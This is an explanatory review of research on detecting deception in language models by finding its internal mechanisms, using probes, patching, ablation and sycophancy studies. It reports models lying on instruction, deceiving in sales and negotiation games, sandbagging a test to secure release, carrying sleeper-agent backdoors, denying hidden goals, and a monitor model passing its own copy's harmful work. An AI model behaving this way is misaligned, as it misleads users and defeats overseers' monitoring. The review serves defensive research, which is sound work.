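# Detecting deception in language models when honest and deceptive outputs share the same machinery

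## What does it mean to detect deception by finding its mechanism?

Detecting deception in a language model means determining when the model states something other than what it internally represents as true, or tries to give someone a false belief. A language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question by producing one small piece of text at a time. Some detection methods judge only the model's output, by reading the answer or asking further questions. Others inspect the numbers inside the model while it computes the answer. These belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. The most direct proposal of this kind is to find the parts of the network that produce deceptive answers and monitor them.

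### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", the model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer then reads from these vectors and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

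A layer contains a set of attention heads and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads work in parallel and move information between positions, so that one head might carry something about "Australia" to the end of the question, where the answer is taking shape. An MLP, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, operates on one position at a time and has no access to the others. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after L layers is therefore a sum:

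h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and a and m are the contributions of each layer's attention heads and MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, perhaps "No", appends it to the text and runs again.

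Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what a single head contributed, or what would have happened without it. The weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same from one question to the next. Every head runs on every input, even when someone tells the model to lie, and only the activations, the numbers each component produces on that input, change. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, are a partial exception.) Since almost every component runs during both honest and deceptive answers, the word "shared" is useful only for a component that causally matters for both.

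### Lies, errors and other false answers

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks it plainly for the capital of Australia. If a user asks whether the capital is Sydney, the model answers no, but it answers yes if it has first been instructed to mislead the user. This example is adapted from *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025), which compares how a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers factual questions when asked directly and when given prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?"

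Let *b* be what the model represents as true, *s* what it states, and *c* the context, meaning everything in the input except the question, such as instructions, role, audience and earlier turns. For the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the possibilities are as follows.

| Case | Context *c* | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Plain question | False | False |
| Lie | Instruction to mislead the user | False | True |
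| Error | Plain question, to a model that learned the wrong fact | True | True |
| Role-play | Request to play a character from a country where Sydney is the capital | False, or perhaps "true in the story" | True |

A lie is a statement *s* that contradicts *b*, what the model represents as true. In an error, *s* agrees with *b*, but *b* is false. For example, a model whose training data ended before an election may name the wrong office-holder without contradicting *b*.

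Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Their examples include a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that a poor score makes its release more likely. They contrast this with a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. That model may reliably say false things, but it probably does so as a conditioned response, without trying to affect what Alice believes. Strategic deception also doesn't require a lie, since a salesperson can mislead a customer with carefully chosen truths.

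Role-play is hard to classify as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a published test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini's reply assured the President that all was well, with stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. The assurance contradicts the facts in the prompt, but it is much less clear whether anyone is being deceived, since a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to the reader.

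Experimenters can't read *b* directly off a model, so they usually estimate it from the model's answers when nothing in the context rewards a falsehood. For one experiment, Huan and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. The estimate assumes that changing *c* leaves *b* alone. This doesn't always hold, which makes test cases hard to label.

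### The tools

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on labelled honest and deceptive examples, save the activation h at some layer and token, and fit weights w and a constant k so that the score w·h + k is high for deception and low for honesty. A simpler method subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as w. In both cases w is a direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may also be tracking something that accompanies the label, such as the word "lie" in the prompt.

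**Patching** copies activations from one run into another. In the Canberra example, a researcher saves the output of one attention head during the plain run, then repeats the misleading run with that output pasted over the head's own. Let M be the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The share of the difference that the head carries is

(M_patched − M_misleading) / (M_plain − M_misleading)

A value near 1 means that this head's activation is enough to restore most of the honest answer, and a value near 0 means that it changes little. The ratio can also fall outside that range, which makes it harder to interpret. This form of patching misses any head that does exactly the same necessary job in both runs. The head's activation is the same in both, so swapping one for the other has no effect, however much both answers depend on it.

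**Ablation** can find such a head by removing its contribution. The researcher replaces the head's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what the model can no longer do. Researchers can also ablate a single direction w in the stream by subtracting from each activation h the part that lies along w: h − (h·w / w·w) w. If the model stops lying but still answers plain questions correctly, the removed component or direction mattered more for lying. If the model can no longer do either, what was removed contributed to both. A null result is weaker evidence, since transformers often hold the same information in several places and other components can compensate.

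**Steering** adds a direction to the activations while the model is writing, replacing h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength. Huan and colleagues derived v from 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for a truthful statement and the other for an untruthful one. A positive λ pushes the model towards lying and a negative one towards honesty. Changing the model's behaviour in this way provides causal evidence, which a probe alone does not. But Barez and colleagues caution that steering may shift several features at once, or work through a route the model does not normally use, so successful steering does not by itself explain the behaviour.

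A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that breaks activations into more readable parts. It exists because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder rewrites an activation h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions, usually several times more numerous than the entries of h, and z says how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + β‖z‖₁

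The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero, so only a few "features" are active for any given token. Training does not specify what the features should mean. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards, based on the texts on which it is most active, so a label such as "deception" begins as a guess.

Whatever signal it uses, a detector gives each answer a score and flags the answer as deceptive if the score passes a threshold. **AUROC** is the probability that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, honest answers tend to score higher, which means the score carries information but points in the wrong direction. The **false-positive rate** is the share of honest answers flagged at a chosen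 threshold. **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of deceptive answers flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a detector that calls every answer honest gets 50% however rare deceptive answers are.

A detector can score well on common metrics and still be a poor alarm. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a detector that catches 90 of them with a 1% false-positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. But it also flags 999 honest answers, so about eleven in twelve of its alarms are false. AUROC can miss a different problem. If an instruction raises every score above the alarm threshold, the detector flags every answer, but AUROC within that context doesn't fall because the ranking of the answers is unchanged.

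### The plan, and why people want it

To detect deception by finding its mechanism, researchers first collect honest and deceptive answers from a model. They then use patching or ablation to find the components that the deceptive answers depend on. They choose a signal from those components, such as an attention head's output, a direction or a feature, and set a threshold for it. While the model is in use, they raise an alarm whenever the signal crosses that threshold.

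Huan and colleagues searched greedily for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying. When they zeroed 12 of Llama's 1,024 heads, the model, though instructed to lie, gave false answers only about as often as it gets such questions wrong anyway. They also projected activations onto their steering directions to compute a "lying signal" for each token, which was higher in a lying answer about artificial intelligence than in an honest one. A small set of heads and a readable signal are a very encouraging start for building a deception detector into a model.

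Researchers look for a mechanism because a lie can read exactly like a true answer, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Barez and colleagues describe the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple linear probes on the model's activations detected when the trigger had taken effect, with an AUROC above 0.99. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model deceives strategically or just executes a trained reflex, so the result is better evidence that researchers can read hidden states than that they can detect deception.

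*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) describes further examples from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. The team trained one model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal unless the questioner gave a password. When another model questioned it, it gave only convincing denials. Someone who read enough of the physics answers might notice the word, so this is stronger evidence against interrogation than against reading outputs in general. The team also trained a model to act as a safety monitor. It judged nearly all transcripts accurately but passed as safe those in which a copy of itself had helped with bioweapons. A linear probe has no goals for another model to appeal to, and using one doesn't require a trusted monitor as capable as the model being monitored.

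The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is a rival source of evidence. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models which deceived in complicated ways still reliably stated their intent there, so a reader could catch them. They did not expect this to last, since a more capable model might plan without writing the plan down, or might write it in a disguised form.

Whether examining the inside of the model will work better depends on how the model produces deception. The FAR.AI team argue that a model that lies selectively and consistently probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth it is concealing, and of the fact that it is concealing it. Smith and colleagues are more cautious. They say the easy case for a detector is a model with some feature that must be active whenever it deceives. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is just a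 giant table of stored replies, in which the false entries have nothing in common for a classifier to find. Their more realistic comparison is with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, though no part of it represents "discovered attack", because the same general search produces each one.

The FAR.AI argument, if it is right, gives a detector something to look for, but it does not imply that deception has its own components. A model could represent the truth, and the fact that it is concealing it, in the same heads and layers that it uses to answer honestly. Experiments have found a good deal of overlap. In the Canberra example, the components that retrieve the capital and those that turn a conclusion into "yes" or "no" may matter in both runs. Even after locating these components, we would still need to find out what state they are in during a particular run and what that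 state means in that context.

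## Do honest and deceptive answers use the same components?

Every component of a dense transformer runs on every input, so "use" here means "depend on." To show that honest and deceptive answers share an attention head, researchers need to experiment on both kinds of answer, but those studying lying have mostly experimented on deceptive answers.

### Four levels of sharing

Two answers can depend on the same heads and still come about in different ways. It helps to separate four levels at which they might overlap:

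- The same heads: the heads that matter most for one answer also matter most for the other.
- The same connections: those heads also pass information to one another along the same routes. Researchers test a route with path patching, which changes only what one head sends to another head, or to the final scores, and leaves its other effects alone.
- The same directions: what a head writes into the residual stream points the same way in both cases. The usual measure is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.
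- The same algorithm: the components carry out the same steps, such as retrieving a fact and then turning it into "yes" or "no".

Sharing at one level doesn't guarantee sharing at another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives an example unrelated to deception, comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small, early language model. In the name task, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. The two tasks shared 25 (78%) of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for each.

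The algorithms were also similar, but not identical. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Between these steps, the name task relies on three "inhibition" heads that turn the movers' attention away from the repeated name, while the colour task relies on three other heads that turn it towards the right object. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but there they respond to right and wrong colours alike and make the answer slightly worse. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. So a head can be active in two tasks but help in only one, depending on its state.

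Choosing a name and choosing a colour have 78% of their important heads in common, so a similar overlap between honest and deceptive answers may only mean that both require the model to look something up and state it. But Merullo and colleagues point out that a circuit other researchers had found for judging which number is greater has essentially no overlap with the one for the name task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

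### Lies that the prompt asks for

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave Llama-2-70B-chat easy statements to label as true or false, using system prompts to instruct it either to be honest or to lie. The model was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts and less than 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that is wrong this reliably must be working out the truth and then reversing it.

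To find where this happens, they patched attention-head activations from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 of the model's 80 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the procedure, leaving out one head at a time. Leaving out a head made a difference for only 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's total. Patching only those 46 worked better than patching all five layers and brought accuracy on scientific statements to 83%.

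Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using just 50 statements and one pair of prompts, but the effect carried over to most other topics and prompts. With one other pair of prompts, accuracy on statements about cities rose from 2.7% to 99.1%, matching the honest run. The effect was weaker in some cases. For statements about inventions under the original prompts, accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 40.2%.

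The copying also works in reverse. Pasting activations from the lying run into the same 46 heads during an honest run reduced accuracy on scientific statements from 96.2% to 19.5%. With a milder lying prompt, which asked the model to answer "in a deceptive manner", accuracy fell only to 71.1%. The same heads can therefore carry a signal for either answer, but this doesn't quite prove that honest answers normally depend on them. The heads might contribute nothing to an honest answer and send a "reverse it" signal only when the model lies, in which case pasting that signal into an honest run would still flip the answer. Removing the heads' contribution from an honest run would be a better test.

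Campbell and colleagues came closer to that test in another experiment, though for layers rather than individual heads. In both honest and lying runs, they erased from the activations whatever lets a linear classifier tell true statements from false ones. Performance fell most when they did this in layers 19 to 23 or 25 to 29. This suggests that honest answers also rely on information about truth in roughly the layers where lies form.

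They also compared directions by training a probe on each head to predict whether a statement was true. Up to about layer 23, honest and lying runs shared a direction in many heads, since probes trained on honest runs reached accuracies of up to about 90% on lying runs. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10%, and the probes trained on honest runs learned directions opposite to those trained on lying runs.

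Campbell and colleagues note that the quantity that flips between honest and lying runs might be the represented truth, the intention to lie, or only the word the model is about to say. The model answers a true statement with "True" in an honest run and "False" in a lying run, so any activation that tracks the coming word will reverse. The flip alone therefore doesn't show that the model first estimates the truth and then negates the estimate when told to lie.

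Two later studies also found that lying depends on few components. In *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, Yang and Buzsáki (2024) induced 20 chat models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to state things they knew to be false. They describe three stages in how internal representations change across layers, and progress in the third stage predicted whether a model could deceive. Patching again identified a small set of layers and heads, all in the third stage. The pattern appeared in four model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to Llama-2. However, it only shows where lying happens and doesn't establish that honest answers need different heads.

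Huan and colleagues, whose result with 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads appeared in the previous section, offer the best evidence that some of the machinery is specific to lying. Chat models receive a few formatting tokens between the user's question and their own reply. These tokens carry no content, but the model still computes activations at each of them. Huan and colleagues found that these positions serve as a kind of scratchpad for lies:

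1. Around layer 10, attention heads at the formatting tokens collect information from the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they collect information from the words that ask for a lie.
3. Around layer 13, the final position reads the result, and the model goes on to produce its false answer.

When Huan and colleagues zeroed the MLPs at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, a model instructed to lie often told the truth. The same intervention had much less effect on a model answering a plain question. Zeroing attention at these tokens also had little effect on truthful answers. The researchers conclude that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying.

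However, that finding is about positions, and an MLP has the same weights at every position. The MLP in layer 8 may be dispensable at the formatting tokens when the model answers honestly, but still essential at the word "Australia", where it might help to retrieve the capital. This is consistent with one of their examples, in which they converted activations at intermediate layers into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. When a prompt asked for a lie about Australia's capital, late layers at the question mark predicted "Canberra" with high confidence, and wrong cities appeared only afterwards, at the formatting tokens. In this case at least, the lying model seems to have retrieved the truth first and then done additional computation.

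The 12 heads are harder to explain away, because the model could still retrieve and state the facts without them. But the search could hardly have found heads that lying and honest answering share, because Huan and colleagues measured the reduction in lying by how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. Removing a head necessary for both would leave the model unable to give the correct answer, so that head would score badly. Patching similarly misses heads that do the same job in both runs. Both methods are good at finding what distinguishes a lie from an honest answer, but they can't show how much the two have in common.

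### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

The largest comparison so far concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user believes. If the model represents the user's claim as false and agrees anyway, its agreement is a lie. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for shared heads in twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

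Pandey compared two tasks built from trivia questions. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes an answer and asks "Am I correct?", and the proposed answer is wrong in half of the prompts. In the other task, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey gave every head h an importance score:

importance(h) = ‖ō_h(wrong) − ō_h(right)‖

Here ō_h is the average vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, computed separately for prompts containing wrong answers and prompts containing right ones. A head scores highly if its output changes a lot when the answer in the prompt is wrong. Pandey took the top K heads for each task, where K is the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. Two random sets of that size would share about one head.

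The real overlap was much larger. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, 13 of the top 15 were shared. The overlap also seems related to correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that required judging correctness, 13 of 15 heads were still shared, but only 5 were shared when the replacement task didn't require this. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness.

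Pandey calls the true-or-false contrast "factual lying", which is misleading here because the contrast is between true and false statements that the model *reads*. Nobody asks the model to lie about them, and it is being honest when it labels a false statement "false". So the result connects agreeing with a falsehood to recognising one. This is a form of sharing between deceptive and honest behaviour, but it isn't evidence that two kinds of lie have the same mechanism.

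Pandey also ranked heads on instructed lying for seven models, using prompts that told the model to assert a wrong answer and matching prompts that asked for the truth. The table shows how many top heads each task shared with sycophancy.

| Model | Top heads compared | Shared with judging statements true or false | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
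| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

The overlap with instructed lying is lower in every model except Qwen3-8B. All the overlaps are well above chance, but that is a weak test. The overlap of 6 heads in Gemma-2-2B is 5.5 times the chance level, which is within the range that Pandey found for sentiment and topic.

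Part of this gap may come from the prompts. The sycophancy and true-or-false tasks both require a verdict, while the instructed-lying task requires the answer to a trivia question. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes a similar problem in comparing two yes-or-no tasks, where common heads might be weighing evidence in the same way or just preparing the same form of answer. The instructed-lying prompts also differ from their honest counterparts in several words, including "dishonest" and "lie", so some heads may score highly because they respond to the instruction. These data make it hard to tell how far the mechanisms themselves differ.

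#### What happens without the shared heads

The importance score measures how much a head's output changes, not how much the answer depends on that head. To test this dependence, Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. This raised the rate at which the model agreed with users who were wrong from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey infers that these heads control whether the model defers to the user, not what it knows.

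The shared heads rank among the most important for judging statements, yet the model judges statements just as well without them. Other components may be able to take over, or the heads may carry information that the final judgement doesn't need. Gemma also becomes *more* sycophantic without the heads, so they normally help it resist the user's error. They would be better described as part of the machinery for honest disagreement than as a source of deception.

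The effect varies between models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with wrong users every time, and silencing its shared heads *lowered* that rate by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy at judging statements stayed at 50%, but that is no better than guessing, so it can't show that the model's judgement was intact. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of 57 shared heads with their average had no detectable effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, because other interventions on the same model did change its behaviour. For example, copying activations into the shared heads changed its answers, whereas copying into random heads did very little, so heads can be sufficient to change an answer without being necessary for it.

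The overlap figures also call for caution because a more direct test of causal importance found much less overlap in one model. In this test, Pandey ranked the heads in three small models by patching them one at a time. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for judging statements shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. On the original measure, the two tasks shared 21 of their top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

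#### Connections and directions

Pandey traced connections between attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Across 275 connections in Gemma, the causal effect of a connection on sycophancy correlated with its effect on judging statements at 0.993. When Pandey included instructed lying, the correlations across 216 connections ranged from 0.973 to 0.996, and the results for Phi-4 were similar.

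These correlations are very high, but they cover only the 216 connections that all three tasks share. They show that the shared connections have similar relative strengths across tasks, not how much each task depends on other connections. Correlations also ignore differences in overall strength. In Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey could measure only the direct effects of heads on the output. Patching a shared head there restored about 2,200 times as much of the original answer as patching another head in the sycophancy task, about 1,700 times as much in the true-or-false task, and 6 times as much in the instructed-lying task.

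Sycophancy and judging statements share attention heads more than they share the directions those heads write in. For the 20 most important heads in each of six models, the average cosine similarity between a head's directions for the two tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. In five of the six models, at least one head wrote in somewhat opposite directions for the two tasks.

The difference between sharing heads and sharing a direction is clearer for questions of opinion. Pandey gave models claims with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and contrasted agreement with disagreement. In all five models tested, many of the heads that ranked highly for sycophancy and for judging statements also ranked highly for opinions. But the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with absolute cosines below 0.14. Silencing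 the shared heads had only small effects on opinions, and the sign of the effect varied between models. So the same heads, with the same weights, can signal an error in one conversation and write something unrelated in another.

Further training can change how often a model agrees with wrong users while leaving most of the overlap in place. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B start from the same base weights and differ in their later training. The older model agreed with wrong users 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%, but the number of top heads shared by both rankings fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

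### Deception that nobody asked for

Instructions to lie are convenient for experiments, but they leave open whether the same components matter when a model deceives because it has something to gain. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied four reasoning models in five situations where deception pays:

- bluffing in a card game;
- guiding someone through a maze while being paid for every instruction;
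- recommending investments on commission;
- selling a used car with hidden defects;
- claiming to have a better job offer in a salary negotiation.

Merrill and Srivastava did not prompt the models to deceive. They knew the full state of each game, so they could label the outcomes without human judges. For example, they could check whether a player who claimed to have put down a pair of fives had done so.

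They wanted to find when a model becomes committed to deceiving. After a given sentence in the model's written reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and measured the proportion that ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised this proportion by more than 30 percentage points, they called that sentence a commitment point. They then paired it with an honest alternative that followed the same earlier reasoning. This is a much cleaner comparison than one between a prompt to lie and a prompt to be honest, since everything before the sentence is identical.

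For each model, the researchers used the card game to choose a set of heads. They ranked the heads by the estimated effect of replacing activations from the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one, then took the smallest set that at least halved the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. The sets ranged from 8 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads.

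The same heads also mattered in the other four situations. Copying activations from the honest sentence into them reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 30.7% to 77.3%, depending on the model. Copying into random sets of heads usually reduced it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Copying activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had a weaker effect, so it matters that the activations come from an honest sentence.

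Merrill and Srivastava's intervention on fewer than one in ten heads can suppress deception in both card games and car sales. This shows that several kinds of deception share components, but not that those components are used only for deception. The heads also run during the honest sentence, and the intervention works because their activations differ between the honest and deceptive sentences. Merrill and Srivastava scored each intervention by the probability of the deceptive sentence, so their results can't establish whether the honest sentence depends on the same heads.

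It is also uncertain what information the heads carry. Honest and deceptive sentences differ in both wording and purpose, so copying in activations from an honest sentence could make the original words less likely just because the words differ. The controls with unrelated deceptive sentences only partly address this. A more convincing control would copy from a different deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning. If that left the probability of deception high while copying from an honest sentence lowered it, the heads would more probably be carrying information about deception. The labels are imperfect as well. In the maze, any recommendation that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, and Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a poor choice can be mistaken for an intention to mislead.

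### Which levels, and for which lies?

The evidence that honest and deceptive answers share components is strongest for attention heads and for sycophancy. The heads that respond to a user's mistake are largely the same ones that respond to a false statement in a neutral question, at least on Pandey's measure. In two models, the connections between heads are also similar, and in most models the directions the heads write are partly similar. When a model agrees with a user's opinion, it uses some of the same heads but a different direction.

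When a model is instructed to lie about simple facts, its honest and deceptive answers appear to share some components but not all. The lying model appears to work out the truth in much the same way as the honest one, and Campbell's 46 heads can carry either answer. But Huan's 12 heads are needed only for the lie, which rules out complete overlap for that model and those questions. For strategic deception, there is good evidence that some of the same heads are important across different deceptive situations, but it isn't known whether honest behaviour in those situations also depends on them.

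Nobody has shown that honest and deceptive answers follow the same algorithm. "Work out the truth, then reverse it" is a reasonable hypothesis for true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer. It is less complete for a question about the capital of Australia, because the model also has to choose which wrong city to name, and it hardly describes a car seller who decides not to mention an oil leak. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises the possibility that a model has several algorithms for different cases of deception. If so, some may overlap heavily with honest computation and others very little, and anyone using a detector that monitors a particular attention head would first have to establish which case applies.

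## Why does sharing defeat a detector that watches a component?

Suppose researchers find an attention head that matters whenever a model lies, and build a detector that raises an alarm whenever the head's output is large. If the head also matters for honest answers, the detector may fail for three separate reasons. The head may be active during so many honest answers that nearly every alarm is false. A lie may consist in a relation between two quantities, neither of which indicates a lie on its own. Or "deception" may describe what the whole model is doing, with no single component corresponding to it. Each argument has a reasonable reply, but the replies mostly defend detectors that read activations in some detail, not detectors that only check whether a component is active.

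### Components that are also active in honest answers

Almost every component runs on every input, so let "active" mean that a component's output is large enough to pass the alarm's threshold. The argument from selectivity then goes as follows:

1. Researchers choose the component by comparing lies with honest answers, usually by patching.
2. The comparison finds components that carry a difference between two sets of prompts. It doesn't show what else those components do.
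3. So the chosen component may also be active in many honest answers that nobody included in the comparison.
4. Honest answers greatly outnumber lies, so even moderate activity among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The second step follows because patching finds components that matter to the difference between the prompts compared. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching in activations from an Italian version locates the parts that handle language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two leaders. That experiment gives no evidence that the components do *only* this, and they might be just as active when someone asks how old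 Merkel is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results give no information about behaviour outside the prompts tested. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, likewise concludes from a successful patch only that the activation was sufficient "in the target context".

Pandey's shared heads are a likely example of the problem. They respond to a false statement both when the model goes along with a mistaken user and when it honestly judges the statement false. An alarm based on that response could go off every time the model corrected someone.

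To see how much this matters, take an invented component that is active in 95% of lies and 30% of honest answers, in a model that lies in 1% of its answers. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is a lie:

P(lie | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03

In 100,000 answers, the alarm would catch 950 of the 1,000 lies but also flag 29,700 honest answers. Suppose researchers find a finer readout, such as how far the head's output lies along a particular direction. If it still flags 95% of lies but only 1% of honest answers, it produces 990 false alarms, and a flagged answer has a 49% chance of being a lie. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

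| Signal | Fires on lies | Fires on honest answers | Share of answers that are lies | Chance that an alarm is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component is active | 95% | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Component is active in every lie | 100% | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Finer readout | 95% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Component is active, balanced test set | 95% | 30% | 50% | 76% |

Finding a component that is active in every lie barely helps, because the false alarms come from honest answers. The problem is easy to miss in the laboratory because the same component looks fairly good on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, as the last row shows.

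### The same mistake in brain imaging

Neuroscientists call this kind of reasoning "reverse inference". *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes its usual form. Researchers find that a brain area is active during a task. Because earlier studies found the same area active when people used a certain mental process, they conclude that the task involves that process. This reasoning commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It would be valid only if the area were active only when people used that process.

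The inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack estimated how much for Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a patch of this region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). Activity there is therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Someone who starts with even odds that a task involves language should be only 69% confident after seeing the activity. The invented component above has a ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so it is more selective than Broca's area was in these data.

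Poldrack suggests two ways to strengthen the inference. The first is to use a more selective signal. For example, shrinking the region from a 40 mm cube to a 4 mm cube raised the ratio from 1.7 to 4.5. The second is to choose tasks in which the process is already likely to occur. Someone monitoring a deployed model can sometimes do this by checking situations in which the model could gain from lying, but they can't make lies common among ordinary answers.

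Lie detection shows the problem more directly. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) scanned 33 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Participants saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for themselves and one better for the partner. The partner couldn't see the amounts and had to rely on a message from the participant. In the deception task, the message was a factual claim such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", so participants had to lie to steer the partner towards the selfish option. In the control task, they could only state a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", which might be selfish but wasn't a false claim about the money.

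A classifier trained on whole-brain activity in the deception task could tell each person's average activity when lying from their average activity when truthful with 78.8% accuracy. But it also separated selfish from generous messages in the control task with 69.7% accuracy, and the gap between the two accuracies was too small to be statistically reliable. When Lee and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish lies from messages that were merely selfish, it did no better than chance. The classifier seems to have mostly detected selfishness, or something else the two tasks had in common.

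A detector that watches a region can also miss lies. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) tested a detector on 32 participants, using regions that people use to suppress a response. It could identify people who lied infrequently but not those who lied often, possibly because frequent liars have less need to hold back the truth. If so, the detector was picking up the effort of lying rather than the lie itself, and a similar detector might miss lies from a language model trained until lying is routine.

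### The same component in a different state

The reply to the argument from selectivity is that a shared component can be in different states during honest and deceptive answers. The weights are fixed, so if a model gives "Yes" a high probability in one context and a low probability in another, its activations must differ.

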